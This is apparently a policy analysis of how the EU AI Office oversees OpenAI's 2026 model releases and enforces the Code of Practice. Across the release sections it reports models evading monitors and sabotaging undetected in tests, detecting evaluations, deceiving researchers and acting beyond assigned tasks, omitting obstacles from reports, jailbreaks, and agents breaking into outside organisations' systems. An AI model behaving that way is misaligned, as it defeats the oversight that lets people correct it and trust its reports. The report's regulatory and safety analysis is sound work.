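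Refusals alone would not be enough. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past them, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker would still have to get past the classifiers. OpenAI therefore tested the layers together. Its automated attacks found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four outside companies then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is good evidence that jailbreaking Astra is hard, though the success of the automated attacks suggests that persistent attackers will find more jailbreaks.

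The defence against unauthorised actions is less convincing. In tests that tempted the models to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did. However, the monitoring depends on reading Astra's reasoning, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says has become harder. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. The monitors also run while the model works, so harm can occur before they intervene. They cannot automatically pause some tasks that customers run through their own software.

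OpenAI answers that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise respects restrictions better than its predecessor. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, partly because the model may notice when it is being tested. The Code's safety margin is meant to cover this kind of doubt, but OpenAI's public documents do not show how large a margin it left.

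The Critical rating also means that OpenAI must add a fourth tier for cyber offence, unless its confidential Framework already has one. OpenAI defines Critical in almost the same words as Tier 3 for cyber offence, the highest tier in the governance framework of May 2026, and the Code requires at least one tier that the signatory's models have not reached.

Neither *Path to Astra* nor the launch statement mentions the Code or the EU. Both justify the release under the Preparedness Framework, whose test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That test is close to asking whether the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI has not publicly explained how it gets from finding the safeguards sufficient to finding the risk acceptable. If Astra went on sale in the EU on 3 September, the AI Office should have had at least an interim Model Report that day and the full one by 24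 September.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a separate summary of that Model Report. It promises in its governance framework to publish details of its assessments in system cards, and the Astra card describes test results and safeguards at much greater length than the Code requires of a summary. The Code does not require the summary to have a particular title, so the card could probably serve as the summary for the risks it covers.

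### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but had cancelled the plan by late September. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. It was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which makes both faults more dangerous. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

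This is the clearest case of a signatory holding back a model it had planned to sell. Measure 4.2 requires this outcome when a signatory has not found the risks acceptable. But the model was reportedly held back because it failed to meet company standards, and the reports do not mention the Code or the EU market.

OpenAI's published tiers alone would probably not have led to this result. They mainly describe capabilities, such as evading detection, but GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have failed because of its tendencies. Under the governance framework, it could have been in the same tier as GPT-6 Astra and still have been much less safe. OpenAI can consider evidence of tendencies in its holistic judgement, and the Code also calls for signatories to consider them when analysing risks.

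The AI Office also receives little information about a shelved model. The Model Report is due when a model reaches the market, so OpenAI did not have to explain to the Office why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Office may have known of the model from the Model Report on GPT-6 Astra, which had to outline OpenAI's plans for the next six months. If OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, Measure 4.2 required it to determine that the risks of that use were acceptable, but no public document addresses this.

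### GPT-6.2 Astra

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again assesses the models under the Preparedness Framework. Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, and Astra is also rated High for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. The earlier GPT-6 Astra was below the High threshold for self-improvement.

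OpenAI's justification again relied on layers of safeguards and on better behaviour in most tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated and was better at evading monitors in some tests. Because the model's safety case depends partly on monitoring, these findings are reasons for a wider safety margin than GPT-6 Astra needed.

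Outside testing led to at least one change before release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, describes a test of whether the model would help users get around the screening of DNA orders. With the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public probably would not have received this help anyway, but a filter failure would have been more serious without the correction.

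SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report 15 business days later, on 13 November. The Code considers 20 business days a suitable minimum for most tests, and the corrected version arrived only a week before the end. This does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are guidance, OpenAI's own tests may have taken longer, and SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological capability. The Code does not require outside tests for biological risks if GPT-6.2 Astra is similarly safe to GPT-6 Astra for those risks.

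On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April. The institute concluded that the results support the Critical rating.

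The test is better evidence of what the models can do than of whether OpenAI was right to release them. The institute switched the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. OpenAI had already assumed that both models could carry out such attacks, so the result would undermine its justification only if it had assumed the attacks would be much more expensive or less reliable than they were in the test.

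The AI Office may not yet have received OpenAI's full reasoning when the institute published its findings. If GPT-6.2 Astra was available in the EU from the first day, OpenAI could use the 15-day extension to deliver the complete Model Report as late as 8 December.

The date could be slightly later if GPT-6.2 Astra is not legally a new model. Under Commission guidelines that METR quotes, everything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) is part of one model's life cycle. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote of reinforcement learning for "future versions of Astra", which suggests that the later versions share a pre-training run. If they do, OpenAI had to send the Office an updated Model Report, and the extension would start from the later deadline for updates. OpenAI does not appear to have published a summary of either kind of report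 apart from the system card.

### How much the Code explains

It is hard to show that the Code caused any of these decisions. OpenAI promised to withhold dangerous models before the Code existed, and the other large developers had safety policies too. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared these existing practices with the Code's safety measures in the month the Code was published. A company that already tests for dangerous capabilities and delays releases will often behave as the Code requires without changing anything.

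The companies' statements on the Code do not help much either. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* announced that the company intended to sign, subject to the AI Board's approval of the text. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could begin to enforce the rules, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, which said that the company's two frameworks help turn principles into practical decisions about risk assessment, safeguards and reporting. OpenAI named no model in it that it had delayed, restricted or changed because of the Code. Its main example was cybersecurity, where it described giving European agencies and companies access to its most advanced models. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* page for customers refers readers to this statement and to the governance framework.

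The Code's influence is easier to see in how OpenAI organises its work. OpenAI's governance framework gives the board of its Irish company a role in overseeing risk, and commits OpenAI to considering every six months whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models. It also adopts the Code's exemption for similarly safe models. OpenAI is unlikely to have written these rules in this form without the Code, although other parts of the framework stem from California's law.

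Companies' public silence about the Code is weak evidence that it had no effect on releases. They have a commercial reason to present caution as their own choice, and their announcements are for customers around the world. A lawyer at OpenAI Ireland may have raised Measure 4.2 when the company discussed GPT-6.1 Astra, without the public knowing. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but those were its own requirements, not the Code's.

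A company treating the EU differently would be better evidence. If a signatory released a model in the United States but held it back in Europe because it could not finish its risk assessment, the Code or the Act would be the likely cause. The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview depended on who the users were and what they wanted to do, and neither company announced a separate standard for Europe.

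## How the AI Office reviews what it receives

The European Commission says developers must send their documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, a secure online platform. Most of the process after that is not public. The AI Act and the Code set no deadline for the Office to review a Model Report, and the Commission does not appear to have published its conclusions on one. A signatory that hears nothing for months therefore can't tell whether the Office was satisfied or has not yet read the report.

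### Technical compliance dialogues

The Office relies first on technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges with developers about how they meet their duties. It has held them since 2025, when the Commission could not yet compel anyone to answer. In the European Commission's help page for companies, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office calls the dialogues a "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. It planned to continue and, if anything, intensify them after 2 August 2026, and to use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

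The Act also provides for "structured dialogues". The Office may open one before it formally requests information, access to a model or corrective measures, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A structured dialogue therefore prepares for a formal step, while a technical compliance dialogue can take place at any time and need not lead to any further step.

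The Office has good reason to start with a conversation. If it wonders why the invented signatory allowed only 2 points for under-elicitation, an engineer can explain the choice on a call, and the Office can ask for the underlying experiments the same day. A formal request is slower. It must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information requested and a deadline, as the European Commission's *Article 91* sets out, and the company's lawyers will probably review every sentence of the reply. Engineers are also more likely to admit that a test went badly if the admission does not open a case.

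Dialogue is also the Office's best chance to influence a release before it happens, because a signatory can discuss its draft Model Report early.

The Office, however, learns only what the company is willing to share. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming while larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This is a serious weakness because the larger developers make most of the models with systemic risk. But the official spoke before the Commission could demand anything, and the companies may have become more open since.

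A developer can be fined for an incomplete or misleading reply to a formal request, but a vague answer on an informal call probably has no direct consequence. In May 2026 Christoph warned that if the first structured dialogues produced only vague assurances, developers would conclude that the Office was reluctant to confront them. They could draw the same conclusion from technical compliance dialogues, and outsiders would not notice, because the Office does not appear to publish what it asked or what the companies changed.

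### The first formal requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

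Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission confirmed them again at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The Commission does not appear to have published a written statement about them.

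As Virkkunen described them, the questions on safety and security concerned:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Each of these subjects affects whether a Model Report is reliable. A finding that a risk is acceptable is less reliable if the external evaluators had poor access, or if nobody would notice misuse after the release. But by her account, the Office did not ask developers why they considered their risks acceptable. Perhaps it saw no need to, because signatories must already explain this in their Model Reports.

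Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, while others had not because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them in the preceding months. A cooperative developer can thus avoid a formal request, at least for a time. In October she mentioned requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), a summary of an interview with European Newsroom. It is unclear which of these companies received requests in August.

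Accounts also differ on how many companies the Office contacted. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* gives a figure of more than 30, without separating security requests from copyright requests. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, gives that figure only for the copyright questions, which went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv's version is probably right, since far fewer than 30 companies are likely to have a model with systemic risk.

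Before the powers took effect, Christoph described two ways the Office could begin. It could ask all signatories to show how they were meeting their commitments, which would reveal gaps early, or wait for a specific failure. He favoured prompt action and pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months after the law began to apply to the largest platforms, and other platforms began to take the rules more seriously, even though no early case led to a fine in the first year. For AI models, the Office chose an approach between the two, acting quickly but leaving out developers it was already talking to.

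The Commission has not published any results of the August requests. Recipients are legally required to answer. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv.

More is known about a second set of requests, which concerned the summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had given the Office documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Office had announced that it would use its formal powers if voluntary cooperation fell short. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported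 the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. This bears directly on release decisions, because OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra depends partly on monitoring.

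In early December, a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July and had released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by the time the spokesperson commented. The case may be slower than a routine review because incidents are harder to investigate than a written report is to read, and because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models in testing. But if an urgent case takes this long, the Office will often finish reviewing a model only after its successor is on the market.

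The Commission has told the public little about individual models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI, but that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU. GPT-6 Astra had come out eight days earlier. Outsiders who do not know whether a model is on the EU market cannot tell whether the Office should have a Model Report on it.

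### What the Office can check

The Model Report alone lets the Office check whether a company followed its own rules. To find out whether the company's tests were good, the Office often needs more. For the invented signatory with the 30% tier for biological risk, the evidence would be roughly as follows:

| Question | What the Office needs |
|---|---|
| Did the company apply its own criteria and safety margin? | The Model Report and the Framework |
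| Did refusals or software crashes spoil a test? | The random samples in the Model Report, and probably many more on request |
| Is the margin consistent with the company's past errors? | Records of earlier assessments |
| Did the risk officer object to the release? | Internal records, or an employee who comes forward |
| Could better prompts or tools raise the novices' success rate? | Access to the model without safeguards |
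| Do the safeguards withstand attack? | Access to the model with its safeguards |
| Is 30% too high a place to begin the tier? | A judgement about how much risk is acceptable |

The Office can run some of the tests in the table without using its formal powers. Once a model is on sale, the Office could try to get around the model's safeguards with an ordinary customer account, as outside researchers do. But it can't use such an account to learn what the model does without safeguards or how an unreleased version behaves. For that, it needs the company's cooperation or has to use its formal power to evaluate models, which it can do when the information it has requested is insufficient or when the Scientific Panel warns it of a systemic risk.

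Access to the model may not settle a close case either. Suppose the Office wants to know whether the true under-elicitation was 2 points or 5, that is, whether novices with better prompts and tools would succeed 24% or 27% of the time. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the Office would need about 1,600 novices in a laboratory, fifteen times as many as the company used. It would more likely try better prompts on automated tests and estimate how much they would raise novices' success rate, but the company could dispute that estimate.

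In the interview that InternetUA summarises, Virkkunen said that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly difficult to evaluate, and that proper tests need highly skilled people, experience and enough time.

In an open letter to EU leaders, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report, for example about computing power and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also signed, Uuk reports. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties currently depend on developers' own declarations. The Model Report does rely largely on such declarations. Independent evaluators' results are an exception, but the developer chooses the evaluators and may do without them for a model it considers similarly safe to an earlier one.

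Even perfect verification would leave some disagreements unresolved. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI treated the model's good behaviour as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. The Office could measure the loss of monitorability, but measurement cannot determine how much loss is tolerable.

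Martino Lena proposes a public list of value judgements, which would let the Office see which choices are common and which companies are consistent outliers. The Office could then ask an outlier to explain its choices. But a choice that every company makes could still be a bad one, so the Office would also need its own view of which choices are good.

### Comparing developers' biological risk assessments

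GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, examined one of the Code's four fixed risks in detail. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues, was published on 19 October 2026. It identifies three obstacles to oversight and makes nine recommendations. The paper relies on the judgement of specialists in AI safety, governance and biosecurity, who worked out how developers could meet requirements that the Code states only in general terms. Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how often each problem occurs in them.

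The first obstacle is that developers' results are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Suppose two companies each report that 22% of novices with access to their model completed a laboratory task. In the control groups, which had only the internet, 20% succeeded at the first company and 5% at the second. The first model added 2 percentage points and the second 17, but a reader who saw only the headline figures would think the models equally dangerous. GovAI therefore recommends a standard format for reporting this added ability, known as uplift. It also wants developers to report how well their safeguards work and withstand attempts at biological misuse.

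The second obstacle is that most evaluations deal with the standard version that companies offer to outside customers. They cover other arrangements less consistently, although these can change the risk considerably. Under trusted access, for example, a company gives vetted users a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's programme for verified cyber defenders lets them get exploits from GPT-6 Astra that the standard settings almost always withhold. If a company had a similar programme for biologists, tests of the standard version would reveal little about the danger from a malicious biologist or from someone who stole a biologist's password. GovAI makes evaluating trusted access one of its priorities.

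The third obstacle is that regulators see little of what happens inside a company when a worrying result appears, before or after release. GovAI recommends set procedures for monitoring, passing findings up to decision-makers and reporting incidents. It also wants developers to link each capability threshold to a specific response. This would be easier to check than the general description of mitigations that the Code requires, because the Office could ask, for example, whether the company switched on a particular filter when the model reached the threshold.

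The Office could answer part of this criticism with its argument for dialogue. It can ask each company to explain an unfamiliar test without waiting for everyone to agree on a format. Tests for biological risk also change quickly, as OpenAI's did for GPT-6 Astra, so a format that prescribed particular tests could soon be out of date.

A standard reporting format can let developers choose their tests and still require the same facts about each one, such as the control group's result, the number of participants and the uncertainty. Separate conversations with companies make results comparable only if the Office asks every company the same questions. Developers could adopt some of GovAI's recommendations at once, but others depend on new guidance from the Office or a revision of the Code. A common reporting format probably needs one of these, because no company can create one alone.

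### Staff, experts and informants

The depth of the Office's review of a Model Report depends on who is available to read it. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety some months before its powers took effect. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Commission's digital department and that department's cybersecurity unit. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Claude Mythos Preview.

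Christoph considers the Office significantly under-resourced. He says that the unit for models with systemic risk is small and that the supply of independent experts who can test such models is even smaller. He cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. This is four times the number in Agence Europe's report, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs. The Office will also need the same people for its new responsibilities for certain AI systems.

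OpenAI alone released three of its most capable models between early September and mid-November 2026. For each model sold in the EU, the Office must be able to follow arguments about biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. It also receives Frameworks, updates and incident reports from every other signatory. Forty people can read all of this, but they can hardly repeat the important tests for every model.

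The Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The Panel can send the Office a formal warning about a systemic risk, known as a qualified alert, and the Office can appoint Panel members to evaluate a model. However, members with other jobs cannot replace permanent staff for routine reviews.

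The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. His tasks include helping to test and evaluate models.

Some of the most useful information may come from people who know what a Model Report leaves out. The Office has opened three channels:

| Channel | Who can use it | Whom the report can concern |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with a developer | Developers of AI systems or general-purpose models |
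| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | The developer of that model |
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Developers of AI systems that the Office supervises |

The Whistleblower Tool matters most for release decisions. If a chief executive overruled the risk officer on a safety margin and the Model Report did not mention it, the officer could use the tool to tell the Office, which promises to treat the information confidentially. The safety chapter's drafters had asked for such a dedicated channel.

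The Commission describes the Complaint Tool as being for complaints about AI systems, not models, so it is of limited use here. None of the three channels seems to fit a university researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards but neither works with the developer nor builds products on the model. The researcher can still write to the Office or publish the result. The developer must then consider the finding if it undermines the assessment.

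### Evaluators inside companies

The Office can repeat few tests itself, so it depends heavily on the external evaluators whom signatories normally have to involve. In July 2026 it presented a plan for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The experts responded positively but raised questions and concerns, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. Some of their suggestions concerned the criteria for financial and management independence. The Code does not settle whether evaluators paid by a developer are still independent of it, but the final criteria could.

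Scores would make it easier for the Office to challenge a Model Report. If a company had relied on a poorly qualified evaluator, the Office could give the test less weight and expect a wider safety margin without finding a specific mistake. However, criteria that are too strict could lead to less testing. Fewer evaluators would qualify, so more signatories might fail to find one and become exempt from external testing.

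The Office is also considering closer access to developers. On 27 November it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as evaluations in which independent evaluators have access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, similar to the access an employee has.

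Embedded evaluators could see things that a Model Report shows poorly or not at all. They could follow a company's discussion about a safety margin as it happens and examine models that the company uses internally or decides not to sell. For instance, the Office received no Model Report on the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but an embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have seen the failed tests.

The Office has put most of the terms of the evaluators' work up for discussion. It asks whether evaluators should see training data, internal logs and incident records, and get advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how long they should stay and on what grounds a company may delay or redact their findings. Evaluators who spend months with a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them, so the workshop may also discuss rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with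 the developer.

So far, companies decide for themselves how much access to give. Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, Martino Lena writes, and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but both depend equally on the company's goodwill.

Hungary wants to give this role to the EU. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper that proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The team would work alongside developers during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow down or stop the development of models it considered dangerous. On 1 December the Hungarian technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, argued for the proposal again before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels, as Bede (2026) reports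 in *Tanács Zoltán*. He noted that Amodei had made similar proposals, but said that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

Hungary's proposal differs from the Office's in the power to stop development. Embedded evaluators would inform the company and perhaps the Office, but the company would still decide. FAST could overrule the company before a release, a power that would require new legislation. FAST would also need many more experts, since a team of five at each of eight developers would take 40 people, as many as the whole Office had working on AI safety in 2026.

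## What happens when the AI Office disagrees

A model is normally on the market by the time the AI Office has read its Model Report closely enough to object, and the Office cannot reverse the signatory's decision to release it. The Office can try to persuade the signatory. If that fails, the Commission can use its formal powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act and impose fines under Article 101. Which of these it can use depends on what the Office thinks went wrong.

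### Three kinds of disagreement

The hypothetical signatory from the earlier examples estimated that 28% of novices could succeed with its model's help, just below the 30% at which its biological risk tier begins. That estimate includes an allowance of only 2 percentage points for under-elicitation. The Office could object to this result on three grounds.

The signatory may have broken its own rules. Suppose its Framework requires an allowance for under-elicitation at least as large as the biggest error in its earlier tests, which was 5 points, and it used a smaller one. The Office then only has to compare the Framework with the Model Report and the test records. It would allege a departure from the Code, because Measure 4.1 requires signatories to apply the criteria they wrote. The signatory would lose its best evidence of compliance with Article 55, although the departure is not automatically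 a breach of that article. A company that ignored its own rule without giving a reason would probably struggle to find other evidence that it complied.

The Office may object that the Framework itself is too lenient, for example because the tier should begin at 15%. Under the Code, it would have to show that the tier is not "appropriate" for the risk or that the method lags behind the state of the art. The signatory would answer that the Code lets it choose the level and that the Commission found the Code adequate. This answer is incomplete because the Commission assessed the Code, not the company's criteria. The Office could also allege a direct breach of Article 55, arguing that a company has not mitigated a risk if it lets more than a quarter of novices succeed without special safeguards. To make that argument, the Office would need its own standard for how much mitigation the law requires,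 because Article 55 does not set one.

The signatory is also unlikely to get much help from arguing that the Office received the Framework before the release and did not object. EU courts protect a company's expectations only if an authority gave it precise assurances, and silence does not count as an assurance.

Finally, the conclusion may be wrong even if the criteria are sound. For example, 2 points may have been a reasonable allowance in March, given everything the company knew, but a new prompting technique shows in May that the model belongs in the tier. In this case the Office needs evidence about the model. It would struggle to argue that the original decision broke the Code, but a signatory does break the Code if it refuses to reassess the model after seeing the new evidence. Article 55 is stricter, because the duty to mitigate does not depend on what the signatory found. A careful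 company would reply that the law cannot require more than a proper assessment at the time.

The same 2 points can therefore result from a broken rule, a lax rule or an honest mistake. The Office will often not know which until it sees the company's internal records.

### What the Commission can request

Article 93 contains the Commission's power to make a developer change something. According to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 93* reproduces, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a developer to:

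- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Point (a) refers to Article 53, which covers documentation and copyright, and Article 54, which requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. It omits Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Read literally, point (a) lets the Commission make a developer write a copyright policy but not redo a risk assessment.

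Commentators have mostly overlooked this gap. Christoph writes that when the Office identifies non-compliance, it can require the developer to meet its obligations, but he does not say that this power is limited to two articles. The European Commission lists "requiring risk mitigation measures" among its powers without mentioning that it must evaluate the model first. The Cambridge Commentary may eventually cover the question, but the Institute for Law & AI launched it with Chapter V only, and Article 93 is in Chapter IX.

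The omission could be a drafting mistake. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents developers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and Article 101 allows fines for infringing any relevant provision. It would be strange if the Commission could investigate a breach of Article 55 and fine the developer for it, but not ask the developer to end it.

The stricter condition in point (b), which deals specifically with systemic risk, could also be deliberate. Legislators may have wanted the Commission to examine a model before telling its developer how to make it safer, whereas anyone can see whether a copyright policy exists without examining the model.

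The European Parliament and Council could have corrected a mistake in July 2026 but did not. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes Articles 77 and 95 but none of the articles between them, which include Article 93. It also leaves Article 101 unchanged. The new Article 56(6) refers to "Articles 53 and 55", so the legislators had Article 55 in mind. The fact that they left Article 93 unchanged is still weak evidence of intent, because they were making targeted changes and may never have discussed it.

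#### What this means for a dispute about acceptability

On the literal reading, point (a) covers only the documentation. Article 53 requires technical documentation, which for models with systemic risk includes evaluation results. The Commission could therefore use point (a) to ask the signatory to correct an incomplete record of the novice experiment, but not to ask for a wider safety margin.

Point (b) fits a dispute about acceptability better, but it requires an Article 92 evaluation, which must be carried out by the Office or by experts the Commission appoints. A worrying result from the company's own external evaluators, or from a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, can give the Office a reason to evaluate the model but cannot replace that evaluation.

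After evaluating the model, the Commission can act on a "serious and substantiated concern" without proving that harm will occur. Point (b) does not require a breach of any rule or mention the developer's own finding, so the Commission could accept that a signatory followed the Code perfectly and still ask for better safeguards.

The vaguest part of the condition is "systemic risk". Carey argues that the Act turned it into a flexible but uncertain legal category. The law treats every model in the top class as having systemic risk, so the presence of such a risk can't be enough to justify a request. The concern presumably has to be about the risk that remains after the developer's safeguards, which again raises the question of how much is too much.

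Point (c) has no condition of its own. On a broad reading, the Commission may request a restriction whenever necessary and appropriate, including for a breach of Article 55 that it has established from documents alone. On a narrow reading, point (c) only describes the strongest measures available on the grounds in points (a) and (b). The wording favours the broad reading, since the three points are listed side by side and only point (b) contains a condition. But this reading has the odd result that the Commission would need an evaluation before asking for a better filter but not before asking for a recall.

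Lawyers and officials describe point (c) as a last resort. Wilson Sonsini, a US law firm, writes of "serious cases", and Christoph refers to the most extreme case. Cornelißen reports that Commission spokesman Regnier also spoke of extreme cases when he said on 11 September 2026 that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Article 93 contains none of these phrases, but the principle of proportionality has much the same effect. For example, a recall over a 3-point difference in a safety margin would be hard to justify as "necessary and appropriate".

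A restriction can be much milder than a recall. The Commission could ask the signatory to offer advanced biology help only to vetted users until the signatory has repeated its tests. That is in substance a mitigation measure, so the signatory might object that the Commission was using point (c) to avoid the evaluation that point (b) requires. No court has ruled on the question.

Regnier's "we" also slightly overstates the Commission's power. Under Article 93, the Commission requests that the developer act. It cannot itself switch off a model on the company's servers, and relies on the threat of a fine to make the company do so.

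### A disputed safety margin, step by step

The following case is invented, but the Commission has the powers described in it. The signatory released its model on 1 March 2027, and the Office received the complete Model Report on 22 March. The Framework's only requirement for the safety margin is that it reflect past errors. The Office notices that the finding depends on the 2 points for under-elicitation.

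In April the AI Office raises this in a technical compliance dialogue. The company says that its testers are experienced and that 2 points is generous. It declines to share the records of its earlier assessments, which it is allowed to do at this stage.

In May the Commission formally requests the records under Article 91. It has to mention the possible fines in the request. The company must answer even if the request is headed "Simple request for information", the heading that Mätzler writes the Office used for its first requests in 2026. For AI systems, the amended Act distinguishes simple requests, which companies need not answer, from binding ones, but Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. If its lawyers reply, the company remains fully responsible for any errors in what they send.

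According to the records, outside researchers once got the company's previous model to score 5 points higher than the company had. Adding 5 points to the new model's score would bring it to 31%, which is in the tier. The company replies that it has since adopted the researchers' technique and will not make the same error again. This argument is reasonable, but nobody outside the company has tested it.

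#### The evaluation

In June the Office consults the AI Board and decides to evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this on two grounds. The Office may check compliance if the information it has received is insufficient, or it may investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The company has answered every question, so it could dispute that the information is insufficient. The Office would do better to rely on the second ground, and the words "in particular" suggest that it need not wait for an alert.

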